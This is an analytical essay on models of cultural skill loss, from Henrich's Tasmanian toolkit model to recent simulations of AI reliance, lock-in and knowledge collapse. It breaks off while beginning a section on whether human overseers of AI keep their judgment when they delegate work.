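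That conclusion is probably right, although the slow spread of a rare variant isn't the best argument for it. Many genes affect abilities such as reasoning, and many of the relevant variants are already common, so the average can shift without a rare variant having to spread. Breeders estimate the change in one generation by multiplying two numbers: how far the parents' average differs from that of their whole generation, and the share of the variation due to genetic effects that parents pass on.

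Suppose AI changed who had children, so that parents scored 1 point lower on intelligence tests than their generation as a whole, and that genes accounted for half of the differences in scores. The next generation would then score 0.5 points lower because of its genes. The Flynn effect, at three points a decade, raised scores by about 8 points over a 27-year generation, 16 times as much. Nobody knows whether AI will influence who has children even this strongly, or in which direction.

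Any effect of AI on human abilities over the next few generations would therefore be mainly cultural and developmental, and easier to reverse than a genetic change. People who had never learned a skill would still have the genes needed to learn it, and could do so if someone could still teach them or they could work it out again themselves.

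## Tasmania's lost tools: a model of cultural loss, applied to AI

A population can lose a skill while still teaching it. Most learners of a difficult craft end up worse at it than their teacher, so the craft lasts only if a few learners match or surpass the teacher and the next generation learns from them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled this process mathematically to explain why people in Tasmania seemed to have lost some of their ancestors' tools. In 2026, other researchers added AI to the model. In their version, people who let AI do their work get better results than those who don't, but the population's skills improve more slowly.

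### The archaeological case

According to Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), people reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, probably on foot. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas covered the land bridge to mainland Australia and left the Tasmanians on an island 200 kilometres from their nearest neighbours. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

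Bone tools are the clearest sign that Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool from about 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools at all. Tasmanians had probably used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, which they also seem to have given up.

Fish bones disappear from the archaeological record at around the same time. Early European visitors reported that the idea of eating fish disgusted Tasmanians. But another archaeologist, Everett Bassett, has argued that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, so the Tasmanians may never have fished much. Stone tools, meanwhile, got slightly better. If Henrich has read the record correctly, an explanation has to cover both the losses and this improvement.

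### How the model works

In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. A learner's most likely result is worse than the teacher's by an amount α (alpha), which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. Results also vary between learners, and β (beta) measures how much. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. So a few learners do far better than the rest, through luck or experiment, and occasionally one surpasses the teacher.

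If the most likely skill level in a generation is m, the Gumbel distribution gives:

- average skill: m + 0.577β
- expected skill of the best of N people: m + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the best person is ahead of the average by β ln N. The next generation copies that person, and on average falls short by α − 0.577β. The change in average skill is the best person's lead minus this shortfall:

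β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Copying errors pull skill down, while variety and numbers push it up. Skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

*Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich, 2006) illustrates this with archery. A grandmaster who scores 150 trains 1,000 beginners, whose most likely score afterwards is 30, with β equal to 20. By the formula, the best of them should score about 180 and can take over as grandmaster. With only ten beginners, the best should score about 88, so the next class will have a much worse teacher.

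Henrich proposed that the rising sea did something similar to Tasmania, by cutting its people off from everyone they might have learned from on the mainland. The effect of a smaller N depends on how hard the skill is. These are the changes in average skill per generation for two imaginary skills, both with β equal to 1:

| | 4,000 learners | 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Hard skill (α = 8) | +0.9 | −0.5 |
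| Easier skill (α = 5) | +3.9 | +2.5 |

The same drop in population reverses progress in the hard skill and only slows it in the easier one. This could explain why stone tools kept improving while more complicated tools disappeared and stayed lost for thousands of years. Talented individuals might have reinvented them many times, but their pupils' errors would have outweighed the gain. The model does not require Tasmanians to have been less intelligent than their neighbours.

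### Did Tasmanians lose their hardest skills?

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) say that bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are fairly easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder. If that is right, the model incorrectly predicts which skills Tasmanians lost.

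The anthropologist Dwight Read had already objected that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), he argues that people are more likely to lose skills because they change their technology or their way of getting food than because they run out of experts to copy.

Henrich had answered earlier arguments of this kind in 2004 by pointing out that people in similar places used far more equipment. The inhabitants of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a colder but otherwise similar climate and hunted many of the same kinds of animals. They had bows, seal nets, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. In a 2006 reply to Read, Henrich also scored foraging peoples by the number of parts in their most complicated tools for getting food. Tasmania scored 7, while the score predicted from its temperature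 was 27.4. Read's analysis had made Tasmania look less unusual, partly by raising the temperature figure for Tasmania alone, to a level that Henrich pointed out would make it a tropical island.

Henrich has the better argument on this point, since Tasmanian technology does seem to have been unusually simple for the climate. But a simple toolkit doesn't show that people once had a more complicated one. Henrich considers a failure to develop these tools as puzzling as a loss. The difference still matters for whether people can lose abilities they already have, and bone points are weak evidence of such a loss.

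### Do people copy the best, and do numbers matter?

Critics also doubt that people learn in the way the model assumes. Vaesen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and show that population size has no effect on skill if everyone learns only from a parent. Henrich had anticipated this objection by considering a mix of the two ways of learning. If a share p of learning comes from the most skilled person and the rest from parents, the change per generation is p times the original formula. Skill then improves or declines more slowly, but the number of learners needed to avoid a decline stays the same. This result assumes that children match their parents' skill on average. If they fall short, a population needs far more people to keep a difficult skill.

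In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people commonly learn first from their parents, then switch to someone who is visibly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Krist Vaesen, who led the 2016 critique, had earlier found in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that the model largely held up under more cautious assumptions about how people learn.

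Comparisons of real societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, such as the risk of food shortages, and only two of them supported an effect of population size. Mark Collard, who co-wrote the critique, had himself found such an effect. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that, among 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones.

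Henrich and colleagues answer that most of these studies counted the wrong people. The N in the model is the number of people who learn from each other, which can be much larger than a single group if neighbours visit and trade. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Andaman islanders, for instance, had more complicated tools than Henrich's analysis predicted. He suggested they might have had contact with mainland Asia, but admitted there was little evidence for it.

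Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, conclude that the complexity of foragers' tools depends on the risk of food shortages and on how often people move, not on population size. They add that even a population of 500 should have about ten people in the top 2% for any skill, so experts are unlikely to be in short supply. But having ten experts doesn't rule out the loss the model describes, because the skill has still declined if all ten are worse than the best person of the previous generation.

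In the laboratory, researchers can control group size directly. Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they learned to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups were more likely to keep both skills and to improve on what they had learned. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports an experiment in which paper planes flew further from one generation to the next when people saw only one earlier participant's work. Planes did not improve when people could study the work of two or four, even though they had better designs to choose from. Having more to remember may have made it harder for them to copy selectively. Neither experiment is strong evidence about thousands of people over centuries, but the second suggests that variety is useful only if learners can pick out what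 is worth copying.

A few other cases of cultural loss are clearer than Tasmania's. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fish spears. Without kayaks, they also had trouble reaching other Inuit who could have taught them. They took up kayaks again after a group from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s. At first they built them in the Baffin Island style, which suggests that they learned from the newcomers instead of reinventing the design. Henrich describes a similar case in the Banks Islands in the Pacific, where people lost the ability to make canoes. They had begun to regain it by the mid-nineteenth century, though their new canoes were cruder than the old ones.

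These cases show that an island people can lose something as useful as a boat, but not that the loss happened in the way the model describes. The Polar Inuit lost their experts suddenly, whereas the model describes small errors that add up over generations. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read's last paper in the original dispute, accepts Henrich's mathematics but not an assumption behind its use to explain toolkits. The formula follows from its assumptions, but whether those assumptions describe any real population is still an open question.

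### Adding AI

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) add two ways of using AI to Henrich's model. With supportive use, a person might ask AI for ideas for an essay but still write it. With replacement, a form of delegation, the AI writes the essay and the person at most edits it. The researchers assume that both uses reduce copying errors (α) and variety (β), because AI helps people reach a decent standard but also steers them towards similar results, and that replacement reduces both by more.

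In one of their main comparisons, supportive use cuts errors by 20% and variety by 5%, while replacement cuts both by 50%. Here is what those cuts would do to a hard skill in a population of 5,000, with α = 8 and β = 1:

| | No AI | Supportive use | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying error (α) | 8 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Variety (β) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| A learner's average shortfall | 7.4 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
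| Growth in average skill per generation | 1.09 | 2.24 | 0.55 |

Supportive use doubles the rate of growth because it removes a fifth of the errors and almost none of the variety. Replacement halves the rate of growth; about one learner in 3,000 still surpasses the teacher, the same as without AI, but typically by half as much.

People choose replacement anyway because it has the smallest shortfall. Suppose the best person in the population has a skill of 100. Someone who copies them without AI can expect to reach about 92.6, someone who uses AI for support about 94.1, and someone who lets AI do the work about 96.3. All three learn from the same expert, so a person who switches to replacement gains at once and still benefits from anything other people discover. Switching also makes a big discovery slightly less likely, a loss shared by everyone.

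In the model, ways of using AI spread through payoff-biased learning, meaning that people tend to copy those who are doing better. When everyone can copy everyone, Zhong and colleagues find that replacement is the only strategy that survives. Once everyone has adopted it, the population may be improving at half the speed it could, but anyone who goes back to working alone still does worse, falling from 96.3 to 92.6.

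Zhong and colleagues call the danger "cultural collapse", though in this example skill keeps rising, but more slowly. For skill to decline, AI would have to reduce variety by more than it reduces errors. If replacement halves errors, skill grows as fast as it would without AI when variety falls by 44%, stops growing when variety falls by 56%, and declines when variety falls further. These thresholds are only 12 percentage points apart, and nobody has measured the reduction in errors or variety for a real skill well enough to tell which outcome to expect.

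The benefit of supportive use also depends heavily on how hard the skill is to copy. The researchers' own simulations use a much easier skill (α = 1 and β = 0.5, with 1,000 people). By Henrich's formula, it would grow by 2.74 per generation without AI and 2.76 with supportive use, so supportive use would add almost nothing. Replacement would still halve growth, to 1.37. In the simulations, the population that started with a few supportive users overtook the one that started with a few replacement users after 18 generations.

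Variety matters more in a larger population, because β is multiplied by ln N. With a million people instead of 5,000, the hard skill would grow by 7.3 per generation with supportive use and 3.2 with replacement, a gap of 4.1 instead of 1.7. The supplement to the paper says that larger populations leave more room for replacement because they can tolerate a loss of variety, but its inequality implies the opposite.

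### Can competition between groups help?

If replacement helps individuals but holds back the population, groups that avoid it should eventually do better than groups that don't. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this could reverse the outcome by dividing 1,000 simulated people into three groups. One started without AI, one with 10% supportive users and one with 10% replacement users. People learned the skill only from their own group but could pick up AI habits from other groups.

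In one run, people copied AI habits within their group 85% of the time and from the whole population 15% of the time, and supportive use spread to all three groups. Without group boundaries, replacement took over. But in a larger test with 100 runs, supportive use prevailed only when people copied within their own group more than about 90% of the time. With weaker boundaries, replacement reached the other groups before their greater variety had time to benefit them.

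The groups have to adopt almost none of each other's habits. Few modern professions seem to work that way, since people change jobs and read about what their competitors are doing. Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and building several specialised AI models on different data instead of one general model. The second idea seems more practical because it could preserve variety without requiring people to ignore what works elsewhere.

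Closed groups also slow skill growth in Henrich's model, where isolation is the original cause of skill loss. Dividing the 5,000 people into three groups that learn only from their own experts reduces growth in the hard skill from 1.09 to about zero without AI, and from 2.24 to 1.20 with supportive AI use. Boundaries that keep out bad habits would have to let good techniques through, and the simulation doesn't show how they could.

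Competition between groups in the larger test favoured supportive use, but this was only the less harmful of two ways of using AI. In the settings given for that test, supportive use cuts errors by 20% but variety by 50%. By the formula, any skill that can improve without AI would then improve faster without it than with supportive use.

### How realistic is the loss of variety?

Some experiments support the assumption that AI reduces variety. Zhong and colleagues cite one by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which AI made individuals' writing more creative but less diverse across the group, and another in which ChatGPT made the ideas people brainstormed less diverse. But the effect isn't inevitable. Zhong and colleagues also cite Wan and Kalman (2025), who found that AI with a range of personas made people's ideas more diverse.

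But these experiments measured how much ideas differ from each other, while β is the spread in people's skill. A hundred short stories could have similar plots and still range from dreadful to excellent. The model depends on the excellent ones, but it uses a single number for the whole spread, so in the model, AI that brings the worst results closer to the average must also bring the best ones closer. Real AI may not work like that. In the customer-support study, AI suggestions mainly helped the least skilled agents, which narrows the spread mostly at the bottom. The model's experts come from the top, so the slight fall in the quality of the best agents' work is more worrying.

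The model measures time in generations of learning rather than years, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that people with AI might get through them faster. In the example with 5,000 people, replacement would match unaided learning if each generation took half as long, and would match supportive use if each took about a quarter as long.

The model also does not measure unaided skill. It counts the quality of an AI-written essay as the skill of the person who used the AI, which others can then learn from. Average "skill" could therefore rise by 0.55 per generation while people became steadily worse at writing without AI. Because the model omits deskilling and never-skilling, which other models include, it may overestimate human ability even where it underestimates human progress.

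### What if the AI improves too?

The results depend most on the assumption that the AI never improves or discovers anything. It reduces errors and variety by the same percentages forever, and every advance has to come from a person who happens to surpass the best human expert. Zhong and colleagues mention that new AI technology might overcome the loss of variety, but they leave that possibility out of the model.

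AI systems have already made discoveries of their own. *Machine culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, including Henrich, argues that machines can add to cultural variety because they can explore far more possibilities than people have time for. Its examples include AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go without studying human games and found better strategies than people had. In 2023, the paper treated it as an open question whether systems trained on human text and images can go beyond what people have already thought of, but AI has advanced a great deal since then.

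The conclusion changes if AI is better than any person at the skill, improves by 3 points per generation, and can be copied just as people can. Learners then copy the AI instead of the best human, and their average skill also rises by 3 points per generation, whether they use AI for support, for replacement or only as a model to imitate. The variety among people no longer affects the rate of progress, because the AI makes the advances. Replacement still leaves people closest to the best available standard (3.7 points behind), so it is now the best choice for the population as well as for each person, at least if only the quality of the results matters.

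This version is no more proven than the original. It assumes that people can learn whatever the AI discovers, as Go players did with some of the strategies that programs found. When people can't understand a discovery, copying the AI would mean asking it for the answer each time. Progress would then depend on the AI continuing to work and improve. If it began to make mistakes, people might not know enough to notice.

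## Models of a population that can choose AI over practice

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, described a simple case in which a population that can copy what other people know does no better than one that can't, even though copying is usually easier than finding things out. Several recent models of what happens when people can ask an AI system instead of learning for themselves start from this result, now known as Rogers' paradox. Other models from 2026 add the loss of skill, which can trap a whole population in reliance on AI.

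### Rogers' paradox

Rogers imagined a species, the "snerdwump", whose environment changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves how to behave, which is risky, as it is for a rat that tries new foods and occasionally poisons itself. Others avoid this risk by copying a member of the previous generation, but they behave correctly only if the one they copied did and the environment hasn't changed since.

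Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing, finding out costs 0.3, and there is a 5% chance each generation that the right behaviour changes. A snerdwump that finds out for itself always nets 0.7. What a copier gets depends on how many others are copying:

| Share of the population that copies | Average payoff from copying | Payoff from finding out |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.95 | 0.70 |
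| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 88% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Copying spreads until about 88% of the population does it, because up to that point copiers do better than non-copiers. Everyone then averages 0.7, the same as if copying were impossible.

Culture obviously helps people, so Rogers concluded that his model must lack whatever makes it helpful. For example, chess and Go players prefer to copy successful players and they improve on what they copy, but the snerdwumps in his model don't do either.

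### Asking an AI that learns from everyone

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to a simulated population of 1,000 people. After each round, the AI's knowledge moves to the average of everyone's, and anyone can consult it without penalty. Learning on one's own does carry a penalty, and works about 63% of the time after allowing for it. The population's collective understanding, roughly the share of people who know the right behaviour, settled at about 0.58 with or without the AI.

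Making the AI unavailable whenever learning alone had the better expected outcome greatly reduced reliance on it but didn't change the long-run result. That result improved when people could reject a wrong answer and then learn for themselves. It also improved when the AI could gather new information itself, provided that it did so efficiently and reliably.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) solves the same problem mathematically for an AI trained on what people write. People stop finding things out for themselves once asking the AI is just as worthwhile, so the AI's accuracy settles at 1 minus the cost of finding out. With the numbers in the table, the AI would be right 70% of the time.

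The strict paradox depends on everyone having the same costs. If the cost of finding out is spread evenly across people from 0 to 0.6, and AI writes 30% of its own training text, the average payoff in Le's model is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI. The people who gain are those who find learning hardest. With equal costs, being able to check answers at a cost of 0.05 also raises the average payoff, from 0.70 to 0.93.

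Both models assume that people who check an answer can always tell whether it is right. Someone who never learned the subject may not be able to, so checking probably helps less in practice.

Le also tested part of the theory on small language models. Each model learned where 2,000 fictional people lived, partly from up-to-date text and partly from text written by the model before it. When 40% of the people moved between generations and 30% of the text was up to date, models that built on their predecessor's training gave an outdated city for 21% of people. With only up-to-date text, the figure was at most 3%. AI can therefore pass on outdated knowledge as Rogers' copiers do, although the experiment didn't test how people would respond.

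In Rogers' model, excessive copying corrects itself because copied knowledge becomes outdated and anyone can return to learning on their own as easily as before. Collins and colleagues also tried a version in which each use of the AI cut a person's chance of learning successfully on their own by a tenth. Collective understanding then settled at a lower level, unless people could also copy each other, in which case they gradually turned away from the AI. If relying on AI makes it harder to stop, a population may no longer correct its overreliance.

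### Why there can be two stable states

Two closely related models from late 2026 explore this possibility: Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, and Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. Their basic set-up is the same. A person who works alone earns s, their unaided skill, which runs from 0 to 1. A person who uses AI earns

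b − cx

where b is the value of AI-assisted work, x is the share of people using AI, and c is a crowding cost. Crowding matters because work done with the same tools tends to look alike, so it stands out less when many people use them.

A person's skill s rises at the rate λ(1 − s) while they work alone and falls at the rate λs while they use AI. Occasionally, each person looks at someone else and may switch to that person's way of working, which is more likely if the other person earns more. They see only what the other person earns, not what they would earn after switching. An AI user who copies an expert starts with whatever skill they have left.

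Frigerio and colleagues first consider a simple case in which everyone has the same skill. If a share x of people use AI for long enough, skill settles at 1 − x. The advantage of using AI is then

(b − cx) − (1 − x) = b − 1 + (1 − c)x

If c is less than 1, this advantage grows as more people use AI. Crowding makes AI-assisted work less valuable, but the loss of skill lowers the earnings from working alone even faster.

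With b = 0.6 and no crowding, the advantage of using AI is x − 0.4. If fewer than 40% of people use AI, people do better working alone and AI use dies out, but if more than 40% use it, everyone ends up using it. The population is therefore bistable, like a single tool user in Krakauer's model. In this simple case, that happens whenever b is between c and 1.

A population that ends up relying on AI at b = 0.6 earns 0.6 per person, although it would earn 1 if everyone were an expert. Nobody can reach the higher earnings alone, because a person who gives up AI starts with almost no skill. If crowding is strong enough (c above 1), the feedback reverses, and some people can keep using AI while others work without it.

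### What it takes to go back

People who work without AI are usually more skilled than average because they practise. Lambiotte tracks each person's skill separately to see how this affects the result. The model measures time in revision periods, each the average time between a person's decisions about how to work. By default, skill decays at a rate λ of 0.2 per period, so an expert who switches to AI loses half their skill in about 3.5 periods.

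In a population of experts with no crowding, the first person to try AI earns b while everyone else earns 1, so AI use spreads only if b is above 1. The speed at which skill erodes doesn't affect this, because nobody has lost any skill yet.

Now start with a population in which everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill. One person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, begins to work alone. While they keep it up, their skill grows, but they may go back to AI at any time. With Lambiotte's default values, the rates per revision period are:

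- holdout goes back to AI: 0.5 + 0.4(b − s)
- holdout wins over an AI user: 0.5 + 0.4(s − b)

Holdouts' skill, averaged over the time they hold out, must be above b for each of them to win over more than one person, on average, before giving up. Otherwise, the return to unaided work dies out.

Ignoring the effect of earnings gives a simple estimate of that average. Holdouts then give up at a rate of 0.5 per period and have a skill of 1 − e^(−0.2t) after t periods. Their average skill over the time they hold out is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The full calculation gives 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts give up fastest. Both states are therefore stable for any b between 0.32 and 1 when people switch only by imitation.

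The 0.2 in this calculation is the speed at which a holdout relearns. The calculation doesn't include erosion speed because these people have already lost their skill. If people relearned twice as fast, the population would return at any b below 0.49.

Training for people who want to work without AI could make a return to unaided work possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. According to Lambiotte, slowing the erosion of skill only delays lock-in. AI that makes its users do some of the work might do more than delay it, if it keeps their skill from falling below some minimum. In the simple version of Frigerio and colleagues' model, a minimum skill of 0.3 with no crowding removes the trap for any b below 0.3. It is unknown whether a tutor that gives only hints would slow the loss of skill or stop it partway.

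The outcome also depends on who has the skill. In one set of Lambiotte's simulations, 70% of people started out using AI, the average skill was 0.6, and b was also 0.6. The whole population went back to working alone if people working alone held enough of the skill, but everyone ended up using AI if AI users held most of it. AI users' skill goes unused, so it doesn't raise their earnings, attracts no imitators, and fades. A survey that measured only average skill wouldn't show which group holds it.

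### How a temporary advantage can last

With imitation alone, a population of experts would never adopt AI, however good it was, because there would be no AI user to copy. Lambiotte therefore assumes that in 2% of decisions, people choose randomly between the two ways of working. This narrows the range in which both states are stable to between 0.48 and 0.82.

Suppose b is 0.6 and most people work alone. AI then becomes much more attractive for a while, perhaps because of low prices, and b rises to 1.2 before returning to 0.6. In 20 simulations of each case, the population never ended up relying on AI after a boost lasting 15 revision periods. It did in 30% of simulations when the boost lasted 16 periods, and in all of them when it lasted 17.

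This is hysteresis again, this time across a whole population. People don't go back to working alone when the price returns to its old level, because they have lost the skill that made it worthwhile.

Erosion speed affects how easily this happens, though not the threshold of return:

| How fast skill erodes, compared with relearning | Value of b below which people return (imitation only) | Share of AI users at the tipping point (b = 0.6, imitation only) | Length of boost that locks in half of populations (2% random switching) |
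|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 0.32 | 71% | 21 periods |
| Equally fast | 0.32 | 59% | 16 periods |
| Twice as fast | 0.32 | 48% | 13 periods |

Lambiotte converts 16 periods into about four months by assuming that people reconsider their use of AI once a week. But an expert would then lose half their skill in three and a half weeks, much less than the 6.5 months estimated for accuracy in practical skills. If 3.5 periods took 6.5 months, the boost would have to last about two and a half years. That is still short compared with a career, but long enough for a profession to notice.

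### When AI beats the experts

When b is greater than 1, AI-assisted work is better than anything an unaided expert can produce. Without crowding, everyone then adopts AI regardless of the population's history, except for the few who switch at random. This would happen even if using AI had no effect on skill.

The trap therefore exists only while AI is worse than an expert, and the loss in output shrinks as AI improves. A population stuck with AI produces 40% less than experts would at b = 0.6, but only 5% less at b = 0.95. When b is above 1, it produces more than experts would. If AI keeps improving, the two stable states may be temporary, since a population that would have rejected mediocre AI adopts good AI.

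Skill disappears just as completely in this case, but this does not count as a loss in the models, where skill has value only for the work it produces. The ability to carry on during an outage or to spot the AI's mistakes therefore has no value in them.

Adoption is not always universal. With enough crowding, some people keep working without AI because their work stands out. Rules can also change the payoff, as the ban on computer help does in Go tournaments.

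The models also assume that AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it. Lambiotte added a bonus for the user's own skill. In an example with some crowding and random switching, the range of b with two stable states was 0.24 wide without the bonus, 0.14 when the bonus was a fifth of the user's skill, and 0.05 when it was two-fifths. A tool that works best for experts is therefore less likely to trap people.

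### Collective lock-in or a divided population

Frigerio and colleagues found that the conditions that protect a population from lock-in can also divide it by skill. The outcome depends on ρ (rho), the ratio of how fast skill changes to how often people switch between using AI and working alone. If people switch often, ρ is small, and everyone's skill stays close to the average. If they rarely switch, ρ is large, and those who work alone become experts while those who use AI lose nearly all their skill. When the lowest possible skill is 0, the average skill gap between the two groups is about ρ/(1 + ρ).

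A skill gap between people who work alone and people who use AI weakens the feedback that causes lock-in. When the two groups have similar skill, both lose it as AI spreads, so working alone becomes less attractive. When the gap is large, people who work alone keep most of their skill even if the rest of the profession has lost theirs, and others can still see that working alone is worthwhile. In the formula for AI's advantage, 1 − c becomes 1/(1 + ρ) − c.

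With a crowding cost of 0.25 and very frequent switching, both states are stable for b between about 0.33 and 0.92. The range narrows to 0.79 to 0.96 at a ρ of about 1 and is gone by about 2.8.

The drawback is that skill becomes more unequal. In one comparison, about 40% of people used AI and average skill was about 0.6 throughout. Nearly everyone's skill was close to that average when ρ was 0.03, but most people were either highly skilled or almost unskilled when ρ was 3. The divided population may be better for a profession, because it still has experts who can teach, but it would be worse for someone with almost no skill who suddenly had to work alone.

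In the model, more varied AI work weakens crowding, so users have less reason to go back to working alone. In one example with a ρ of 1, cutting the crowding penalty from 0.25 to 0.10 barely changed the point at which a population adopted AI, but b had to fall to 0.65, instead of 0.79, before the population gave it up. Zhong and colleagues recommended building several different AI models to preserve variety, which could help discovery but also make reliance harder to reverse.

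### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

A community can also lose knowledge that no individual is responsible for. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how bonds work, from knowledge of a particular situation, such as how much risk one saver can afford. A good decision needs both. People who work through their own problems learn about their situation and also add a little to what everyone knows. For example, a programmer who fixes a rare bug may post the solution online. But the programmer mainly cares about the fix and has little reason to consider how the post helps others.

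In the model, AI agents give good advice about a person's own situation, so people put less effort into learning. Each person's decision is sensible, but the community's general knowledge shrinks. It also goes out of date as the world changes. If X measures how precise the general knowledge is, E is what this generation adds, and V is how much the world changes, the next generation has

1 / (V + 1/(X + E))

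Suppose V is 0.1 and both X and E are 5. The next generation also has 5, so knowledge is stable. If AI halves E to 2.5, the next generation has 4.3, and knowledge eventually settles at 3.9. In the full model, knowledge falls further because people learn less about their own situation when they have less general knowledge to apply to it, which reduces E again.

This spiral can trap the community at zero general knowledge only if effort responds very strongly to its rewards, with an elasticity above 4. A 10% fall in the reward for learning would then cut effort by at least a third. In that case, sufficiently accurate AI destroys general knowledge no matter how much the community starts with. With a lower elasticity, knowledge shrinks but doesn't collapse at any given level of AI accuracy. In either case, Acemoglu and colleagues find that, under a mild technical condition, people's welfare rises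 with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls.

The odd conclusion that near-perfect advice leaves people with almost nothing follows from assuming that advice about one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge, and that the AI adds nothing to general knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, challenges the second assumption and points out that nobody has measured the elasticity. AI already makes discoveries that people can learn from, as it did in Go. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if AI generates knowledge itself, some general knowledge survives even in the collapsed state. How much survives depends on how good the AI is at discovery, which matters more than whether a collapsed state exists.

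One remedy in the model is to deliberately make AI advice less accurate. The critique calls this politically infeasible and instead recommends better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked. That seems the safer recommendation, since better pooling also raises welfare in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, whatever the elasticity.

Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell as people turned to AI for help. The site may have already answered some of the questions people stopped posting, so the fall in activity doesn't measure how much knowledge the community lost.

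### Could basic capacities collapse too?

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) applies similar mathematics to basic cognitive capacities. The model links reasoning about new problems to accumulated knowledge, and AI can strengthen or weaken the links. If reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, the stable healthy level can disappear. With other parameter values, reasoning and knowledge both rise and fall in cycles. The researchers call irreversible decline a hypothesis. The model shows that a collapse is mathematically possible, but without measurements of how AI changes these links, it gives no reason to expect one.

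### Births, schools and other missing pieces

Frigerio and colleagues' model and Lambiotte's both leave out births, schooling and retirement, which probably makes a population of experts look too secure. Experts ignore AI that is worth less than 1, but a beginner's skill is 0. With b at 0.6 and Lambiotte's default learning speed, a beginner who works alone does worse than an AI user for the first 4.6 revision periods, which could mean years in a demanding profession. AI would only have to outperform beginners to attract them. As the experts retired, people who had never learned the skill would replace them, and the profession could come to rely on AI that was still worse than its old experts.

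Schools could counteract this by teaching the skill without AI. A rough estimate from Lambiotte's equations is that, at b = 0.6, a fully trained graduate working alone among AI users would win over about two of them before giving up. But those two would start without skill, and each would win over fewer than one person on average. A steady supply of graduates could therefore maintain a skilled minority, but only a large supply could bring the whole profession back.

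Generations don't overlap in Acemoglu and colleagues' model either. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including overlapping generations would change the model's results on stability. Older people who learned before AI could keep passing on what they know for decades, which would at least slow a collapse. But they couldn't prevent one indefinitely unless some young people learned enough to replace them.

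A model that represents work as a single task may exaggerate how much skill people lose, because in real jobs they can delegate one part and keep practising the rest. Students with calculators, for example, still learned to solve problems. Such a model also doesn't distinguish between losing a skill (deskilling) and never learning it (never-skilling), although a lapsed expert may relearn faster than a beginner learns.

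The thresholds depend on rates that nobody has measured together. If people reconsidered their use of AI every week, but skill took 6.5 months to halve and recovered equally slowly, the simple estimate of the threshold of return would fall from 0.29 to about 0.05. Holdouts would give up long before recovering much skill. Some people and workplaces would also switch well before others, so a profession might change gradually instead of tipping.

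Researchers could test part of Frigerio and colleagues' model with a single survey of AI use and unaided skill. If the population has reached a steady state and skill can fall to 0, the average skill gap between people who work alone and people who use AI should equal the variance in skill divided by x(1 − x), where x is the share of people who use AI. If 40% of a profession used AI and the variance were 0.06, the gap should be 0.25. A very different result would mean that skill doesn't change as the model assumes, or that the profession hasn't reached a steady state. To test whether there are two stable states, researchers would have to follow comparable groups long enough to see whether a temporary difference in access to AI left a lasting difference in how they worked.

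## People who oversee AI systems: can their judgment survive delegation?

The models of AI adoption assign no value to the ability to spot AI's mistakes. But people need that ability to oversee AI systems, which means judging what a system does, noticing when it is wrong, and correcting or stopping it. If the ability comes from doing the work, people could gradually lose it through widespread delegation.

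### The argument in five steps

The case for concern runs as follows:

1. Overseers have to be able to recognise bad output.
2. They learn to recognise it by doing the work.
3. Delegation takes that work away from them.
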